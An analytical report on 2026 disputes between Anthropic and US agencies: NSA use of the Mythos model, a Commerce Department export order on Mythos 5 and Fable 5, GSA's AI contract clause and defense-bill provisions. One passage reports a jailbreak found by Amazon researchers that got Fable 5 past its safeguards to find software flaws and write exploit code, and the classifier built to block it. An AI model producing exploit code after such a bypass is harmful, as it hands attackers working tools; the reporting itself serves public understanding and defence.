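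Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A recently departed official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another said that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised what it had barred itself from using.

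Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, told reporters in April that he did not think Anthropic was a supply chain risk and felt uncomfortable that the government was not using part of the nation's capability, according to Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026). Former officials may exaggerate the faults of a policy they disliked, but his account is more credible because he gave his name and sits on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

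The Pentagon allowed the NSA to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, while still forbidding the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. The NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That is close to the work it would want the model for permanently, so testing does not fully explain the exception. It may be part of the reason, since an agency can test a product it does not trust, and one administration official told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

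That spring, the rest of the Pentagon was still running an older version of Claude without the latest updates, under terms of service that both sides considered too restrictive, Axios reported. Anthropic had offered during the talks to drop nearly all of those restrictions. Because the Pentagon insisted on removing the last two as well, it remained bound by all of them until it could replace the model.

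### Which agencies wanted Anthropic back

On Friday 17 April, Amodei met Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, to discuss Anthropic's wider plans and the government's use of Mythos. Both sides called the meeting productive. Sources told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon.

The Treasury and the Department of Energy had little reason to care about Anthropic's two exceptions. The Treasury helps protect banks from cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy does the same for the power grid. Neither needs a model that will run an autonomous weapon. An administration official made this point in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* and said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic. The official also reported progress between Anthropic and the White House but none with the Pentagon.

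Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and only some government agencies had access. The NSA had the model, and an AI testing centre at the Department of Commerce was reportedly trying it out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not have it as of 21 April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had slowed the agency down.

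No public evidence shows that Anthropic withheld Mythos from an agency to get better terms. An agency that wanted the model had a reason to argue against the blacklist, so the company could benefit from officials' interest without threatening anyone. A second administration official resented this and accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". The official told Axios that the company was using Mythos to win sympathy inside the government, and that it was working.

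The government also reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access, because it thought there was not enough computing power. Officials may have worried that new customers would leave the government with less capacity. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

### The guidance that apparently never came

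In late April, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. One source said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Officials invited companies to "table reads" of possible wording, some of which could have reversed an instruction from the White House budget office not to use Anthropic. A separate source confirmed the plan to Government Executive, and a second person said that a broader executive order on AI might also cover it.

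All of these sources were unnamed, and the White House said that anything not announced by the President was "pure speculation". At the end of that week the talks were still unsettled and no draft was final.

The White House does not appear to have issued the guidance. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on how AI developers would share new models with the government before release. He cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he "didn't like aspects of it". He later signed an order on voluntary safety testing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Neither order is known to have contained a way around the designation.

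Civilian agencies did not strictly need the guidance, because Lin's March injunction had already stopped the government from enforcing the President's ban, and the FASCSA exclusion covered only the Pentagon and its contractors. The guidance would mainly have reassured officials who feared trouble with the White House for buying Claude. Some agencies went ahead without it. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July. The Department of Energy's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude.

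### The NSA contract

The NSA did need permission, because it belongs to the Pentagon. Most of the public details about how it got that permission come from a New York Times article of 23 May, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Unnamed US officials said that Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos, and that Anthropic and the government were "finalizing" a classified contract. They described three features of it:

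- It did not contain the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had demanded.
- It would include an exception to ensure that the NSA did not use the model on Americans' data.
- The White House wanted it to serve as a model for contracts with other companies.

If this account is accurate, the White House gave Anthropic much of what the Pentagon had refused in February. The reported exception for "Americans' data" sounds broader than the guarantee on commercial data that Anthropic sought then.

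The ban's breadth depends on wording that nobody has published. Intercepted foreign messages often have an American at the other end, so a ban read literally would make the model awkward to use for intelligence analysis. It would matter much less to an analyst looking for flaws in a foreign government's software. The officials did not mention autonomous weapons, which are not the NSA's job, so the agency would presumably have had little trouble giving up that use.

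According to the article, the intelligence agencies were comfortable with the limits because the law already prohibits the NSA and CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may gather on Americans overseas. The concession therefore seems small, though a separate contractual limit could still be useful because government lawyers have interpreted such legal limits loosely before.

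White House officials also did not think intelligence agencies needed the "any lawful use" standard, so the contract would have been an exception to Hegseth's January policy on AI contracts as well as to his designation.

### A shortage of chips

The officials attributed Wiles's decision to a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchips" on the government's classified networks. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed these chips. Mythos ran more efficiently on them but could also run on the previous generation, so the NSA could use it on equipment it already had.

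An intelligence agency can't rent the chips from a commercial data centre for top-secret work, as an ordinary company with this problem could, because its classified cloud runs in separate buildings with stricter security. The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for data centres with the electricity and liquid cooling that Grace Blackwell requires. They could move some work to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

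The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to fix the shortage of computing capacity, but Congress still had to fund it. The administration was redirecting another $800 million to get capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for Amazon and other cloud providers to build the data centres.

OpenAI also faced a legal obstacle because its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA. Intelligence officials hoped the Anthropic contract would lead to a similar one with OpenAI. In the meantime, the NSA's alternatives were poor. It could go without the newest models on its classified networks or risk doing secret work elsewhere.

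Anthropic's leverage probably came mainly from Mythos's ability to find flaws, though the chip shortage also made it hard for the NSA to switch to ChatGPT. Treasury and Energy wanted Mythos for the same ability, and much of their work with banks and power companies presumably happens outside classified networks. Both advantages could fade as the government built new data centres and other developers released models with similar abilities.

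### Did anyone sign it?

No public record confirms that Anthropic and the NSA signed the contract. Because the contract is secret, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way, but what has come out since May suggests a looser arrangement.

In June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, a newer version, after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. One of Defense One's two unnamed sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under "prior arrangements". The official who disputed Warner's story said the NSA's testers had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. In August, officials were still calling the NSA's use experimental. None of these accounts relies on a signed contract, though one could have existed, perhaps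 covering only older versions or other teams.

Almost everything reported about the contract comes from unnamed officials, including Wiles's authorisation and the chip shortage given as the reason. Officials who favoured the deal may have overstated how close it was to completion. The White House complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" without saying which were wrong. Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment.

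The legal form of Wiles's authorisation is also unclear. Under Section 3252 and FASCSA, the heads of departments and agencies decide on exclusions, and Wiles, as chief of staff, has no role. She may have spoken for the President, or Hegseth may have agreed to an exception he did not want to announce.

### Several officials, several answers

By summer, what Anthropic heard from the government depended heavily on who was speaking.

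| When in 2026 | Who | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Trump | Said Anthropic was "shaping up" and could "be of great use" |
| Late April | Hegseth | Told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic |
| May | Wiles | Let the NSA keep using Mythos, according to unnamed officials |
| May | Michael | Said Anthropic could not get back into favour, at least "not at the Department of War" |
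| Mid-July | The Air Force | Told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September |
| By mid-August | The Air Force | Told them to "stand by" |
| 1 and 2 September | Lutnick | Said Anthropic was "back on the right side" and had "gotten religion" |
| 3 September | Michael | Posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk |

Lutnick and Michael were each describing their own department's dispute. Lutnick had worked with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, to settle the export dispute. He is quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* as saying "They've done what we asked", but he can hardly have meant the Pentagon's demand, because Anthropic had still not accepted all lawful uses. Michael was probably referring to the FASCSA designation, since Lin had struck down the other designation a week earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its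 Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) notes that he did not mention the litigation.

Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, told Axios that such splits arise when the government makes policy through contracts, because the agency that negotiates a contract can end up setting policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then seek exceptions because they don't want to be bound by the Pentagon's "failed negotiation".

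These exceptions make a threat less frightening to a developer. The President had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but within two months an agency inside the Pentagon was using the company's best model. If other agencies badly want a developer's product, it can now expect some of them to resist a ban, but a developer whose model is easy to replace can't count on that.

The Air Force's reversal may also have weakened future orders. A contractor that removed Claude the week the July letter arrived spent money it could have saved by waiting, because a month later the Air Force no longer required the removal. A Pentagon official insisted that the pause was temporary and the ban absolute, but some suppliers will probably move more slowly next time.

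Divided authority also makes it harder for a company to end a threat by giving in. If two departments make demands, the company may have to make concessions to both, and the second can ask for something quite different from the first. Its other customers notice the uncertainty too. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that companies might avoid working with Anthropic for fear of becoming "the administration's next target".

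An official's promise is also worth less if someone else controls what was promised, so a developer needs to know whether the official can deliver it before making a concession. When Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic, he could speak for the Commerce Department's export controls, but he could not lift Hegseth's designation. Michael's offers in March had a similar weakness, because he was still negotiating wording after Hegseth had signed the designation.

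The President could have ended the disagreement, since Hegseth and Lutnick both work for him. He may not have cared enough to choose, or he may have liked the result. The government as a whole got to use Mythos while the Pentagon kept punishing Anthropic, and Anthropic had supplied the model without first getting the designation lifted.

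## How was the June 2026 export order settled?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government, so Anthropic could not escape the order by giving up federal business. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

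Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in the early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or transferring it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

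The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered everyone except US citizens, lawful permanent residents and American organisations.

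The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law includes "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a German engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Germany. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even for its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston counted as a foreign person too. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. the company had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

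### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to all countries, not just the ones that regulation covers.

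It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

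Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the order's legal basis more plausible than that of the Pentagon's designation. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are fairly clearly technology, so the department could probably restrict which foreign employees handle them. He suggested that some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they helped someone build controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention their answers. It also considered whether the government might argue that a foreign laboratory could extract some of the technology by training its own model on Fable's answers. But the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source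 code from it.

An order limited to the weights would have been much easier to defend, but it would not have stopped the public from using Fable 5.

### What worried officials

The letter mentioned only foreign military intelligence, but in public officials talked mainly about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

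The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts of the company's answer conflict. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Another source said Anthropic had no earlier warning about Fable 5 and got a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic argued on the calls that other models could do the same things, and officials may have taken this as a refusal.

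The administration had also begun to distrust Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in news reports has said there is no basis for this suspicion. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, The Washington Post reported. This worry about which foreigners had the model fits the letter's wording better than the jailbreak does.

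### From impasse to withdrawal

Amodei spent the first weekend trying to change officials' minds by phone, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thought no developer could build them, and many security experts agreed. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

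The two sides then seem to have found an easier goal. Politico reported on Thursday that they were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint way to judge which jailbreaks were dangerous. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, met Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei took a "hands-off role", which reduced friction.

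On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that an annex listed more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

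Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had the stronger safeguards. The order of release makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the technology, because they could approve Mythos users by name but not the general public.

Four days later Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

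### What each side undertook

The withdrawal letter, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes, lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would quickly share information about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already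 doing with the government.

In return, the government dropped the licence requirement, but it made no public promise about how it would treat Anthropic's next model. In its letter, the government reserves the right to bring back the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company is keeping them.

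The government kept some influence over access even without the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which partners would get the model.

### A security measure, or pressure on a critic?

The settlement produced new safeguards. OpenAI was under pressure too, and in the same month it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. The original complaint against Anthropic came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in the company and so had good reason not to invent a problem.

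But the new classifier is a modest gain. The 99 per cent figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, and the classifier wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter.

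Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

Some officials' comments suggest they disliked Anthropic's manner as well as its safeguards. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an attitude fix. Sources also complained that the company had enlisted a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, but a White House official said the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

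Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their approval.

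His answer deals with only one of the letter's two legal grounds. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans had pointed out that the law on emerging technologies separately requires interagency review and public notice, and asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. A review might also have tested the assessment itself. The order came only a day after Jassy's call with Bessent, which left little time to study the jailbreak. If the government was relying on earlier tests, it has to explain why it let Anthropic release Fable 5 three days before, since Anthropic says officials had explicitly approved the release.

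Officials probably had a real concern about the spread of Mythos, and their distrust of Anthropic probably made them quicker to issue a formal order. OpenAI received only a request, but it complied, so the difference in treatment does not prove that officials were punishing a critic.

### Compared with the Pentagon dispute

| | Pentagon dispute | Export order |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Fewer limits on the military's use of Claude | Stronger limits on the public's use, and a role in future releases |
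| From ultimatum to action | Three days | Hours |
| Time to a settlement | None by late November | 18 days |
| Cost of delay to Anthropic | Lost government work and nervous customers | No sales of its two best models |
| Who sued | Anthropic | A customer |
| Anthropic's safety terms | The two exceptions stayed | Stricter |

The export order put much more immediate pressure on Anthropic than the Pentagon's ban, which had let the company keep selling Claude to nearly everyone while it went to court. The Commerce Department stopped all sales of the two models within hours, just after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Fable 5 would most likely return around 22 July, but that the order could last into 2027. It also lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value after the IPO from $750 billion to $627 billion,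 attributing the drop to the order.

Waiting caused problems for the government too. American companies and agencies could not use Mythos 5 to find their own security flaws, and European politicians began to talk about a "kill switch" in Washington. The Pentagon had been able to keep using Claude while it looked for replacements, so it had less reason to hurry.

A lawsuit would have been slow by comparison. Anthropic needed 17 days to get a temporary injunction against the Pentagon's measures, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave its final ruling almost six months after the company sued. Congress also exempted most decisions under the export control law from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, so a company would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

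Anthropic negotiated rather than suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, argued among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), although the model had been on sale for only three days. The department withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed, apparently before any judge had ruled on whether using a model is an export.

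The government objected to limits on its own use of AI in one dispute and wanted tighter limits on everyone else's in the other, and officials can consistently hold both positions. On 5 June Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A week later Lutnick acted against Anthropic because he thought its limits on other users were too weak.

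This also made the export dispute easier for Anthropic to settle. The company already favoured strong safeguards, and on the night of the order it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law, so it could train another classifier without giving up a principle. The published parts of Lutnick's letters do not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice if he had required it to drop the two exceptions to get the models restored.

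## Could general rules replace pressure on single companies?

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department each bargained with Anthropic alone. The government could instead set the same terms for every supplier. That would keep it from imposing harsher terms on a company it dislikes, but would also keep companies from negotiating better ones. Civilian agencies have already moved toward standard terms for AI, and Congress has begun to write general rules for the military.

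### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthful answers and ideological neutrality. In December, the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing policies to match and required suppliers to document and disclose more about their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

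The order covers what a model tells its users, not what the government may use the model for. But it showed how a condition on federal purchases can reach every developer that wants to sell to the government, without officials having to threaten any of them.

Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the order could make models worse. A developer worried about seeming "woke" might do less of the testing for bias against minorities that helps make models accurate. The order allows exceptions for national security. In the defense act for 2026, Congress also told intelligence agencies not to treat the act's AI standards as authority to make a supplier "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". Toh thought this changed little, since agencies could still demand much the same things by citing accuracy.

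### The clause of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, a week after the ban on Claude, GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts. It planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract on its Multiple Award Schedule and gave suppliers two weeks to comment, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft was dated February, so GSA had probably started writing it before the ban.

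Most of the draft dealt with data protection and disclosure. But four terms in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have greatly weakened developers' safety terms:

- **Use.** The supplier grants an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".
- **Refusals.** The system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". The government cannot use this term to demand retraining.
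- **Precedence.** The clause overrides any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the supplier or developer.
- **Privacy.** People at the supplier or developer may look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident.

Suppose an immigration agency buys a model and asks it to rank every household in a city by how likely it is that someone there has overstayed a visa. The agency's lawyers think this is legal, but the developer's usage policy forbids profiling people in bulk. Under the March draft, the policy would not apply, and a filter that blocked the request would breach the contract. The developer might never learn of the request, because its staff could rarely look at what the agency typed.

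Gibson Dunn (2026) read the ban as aimed at filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use, not at the underlying model. Under that reading, a developer could have kept some of its limits by training the model to refuse instead of relying on filters. That would have been an odd result for the government, because filters are easier to correct than trained refusals when they block something by mistake. The D.C. Circuit later cited trained restrictions of this kind as a reason to consider Claude a risk.

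The draft let an agency and a supplier revise the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order if both agreed. But the developer would have had to negotiate for limits stricter than "any lawful Government purpose", whereas an ordinary commercial purchase starts from the developer's own usage policy.

The clause also made suppliers responsible for models they did not control. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, even though it had only accepted the developer's standard online terms and could not negotiate them.

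### What changed after the comments

Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April. On 17 June it published a much narrower version, in which the licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features. A developer could argue that its usual safeguards were among those features.

In its *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, praised the narrower licence and the protection of suppliers' intellectual property. "GSA listened, and it shows," said Jim Carroll, a council official, in the statement.

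Others were less satisfied. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June version. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that a platform company could not answer for other firms' models. Nvidia worried about developers that publish models for anyone to download. These developers may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so they could hardly take on duties to protect it.

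GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it earlier and could add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment.

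| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order | No reported return to the March term |
| Political bias | Neutrality, with "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma | Neutrality, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending use of the model | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
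| Supplier's liability for removal costs if the agency ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The override matters less than it would have in March, when almost any limit on use would have conflicted with a licence for every lawful purpose. If a contract covers only translating documents, a developer's ban on mass surveillance doesn't conflict with it. But an agency can still ask for wider rights in the contract, and the clause would then override any developer policy that conflicts with them.

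Civil liberties groups had objected most to the rules on bias. The final clause drops the list of "unbiased AI principles", although suppliers must still provide documents about them on request. "Hallelujah," said Tillipman, who thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that worried Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She said it could be code for deciding that some content is ideological "and therefore we won't work with you" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

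Her concern applies to general rules of every kind. Even a clause that is the same in every contract can let an official single out one company if its terms are vague and the official decides what they mean. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, also thought an official could use the final wording to coerce a supplier, but he considered it much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts.

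The clause's history is some evidence that developers do better when the government negotiates with all of them in public. GSA dropped "any lawful Government purpose" within about three months, while the Pentagon has kept insisting on it. But the suppliers' objections were largely about liability, intellectual property and foreign components, so they may have won the narrower licence without caring much about surveillance. GSA also was not buying the products to fight a war.

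### What Congress required in the 2026 act

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the Pentagon every year. Because Congress almost always passes it, members add rules to it that might fail as separate bills. The act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI and banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon's systems.

Section 1533 comes closest to a general standard for buying models. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its chief AI office, to write a common framework for assessing the models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the team must set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use.

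Such a framework could have helped in the dispute over autonomous weapons. Amodei thought frontier models were too unreliable to run these weapons. The Pentagon could have tested models, including Claude, against a published standard and excluded any that failed. That would have made at least this part of Anthropic's argument a technical question.

But the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) pointed out in *The NDAA* that developers release new frontier models many times a year. Congress also left the Pentagon to decide how well a model must perform. And a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year within the department, so a powerful model that 50 analysts use on a classified network would not qualify. The act is unclear on how the Pentagon should assess such a model.

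The act also ordered intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce their dependence on suppliers' proprietary technology and make it easier to combine products from different companies. Agencies do not have to use these terms, but those that did could replace a developer more easily and would have less reason to accept its restrictions.

In at least one area, Congress set a rule instead of only asking for a framework. Section 1654 forbids the Pentagon to buy missile interception as a subscription service. It also makes the decision to engage a target an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform. Congress was worried about contractors controlling missile defences, not about AI, and an officer could perhaps satisfy the rule by switching on a largely automatic system. Still, the section shows that Congress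 can legislate on who may decide to fire.

On autonomous weapons more generally, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for 2024 required the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons, and the act for 2025 required yearly reports on the weapons it approves. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to send a written, unclassified notice whenever it waives the directive, giving the reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last. A committee can object after receiving the notice, but the Pentagon does not need its permission to issue the waiver.

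### The bills for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House and Senate versions both dealt with autonomous weapons and competition in AI procurement.

The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include ways to identify who authorises, supervises and stops an attack. The Senate version was much more detailed and set firmer minimum requirements. But it kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did not specify whether the Pentagon would keep its power to waive its own review.

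Neither version seems to match Anthropic's exception, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each strike. The main gain would be that the Pentagon could no longer remove these requirements by revising a directive.

On 8 December 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) described as the final version. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. It includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that any final provision on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from both committees' versions, so those versions are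 a poor guide to what the Pentagon will have to do.

### An attempt to protect companies that refuse

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed a more direct response to Anthropic's treatment. His amendment, which failed, would have stopped the government from blacklisting companies that refuse to let it use their technology for high-risk purposes.

A rule of this kind would let a developer refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose only the sale, without restricting how the Pentagon uses AI. Anthropic got some of this protection from Judge Lin, who found that officials had punished it for its speech. But the D.C. Circuit's later ruling allows the government to exclude a company for refusing a contract term, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. A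 statute could protect the refusal, so a company would not have to prove that officials were punishing its criticism.

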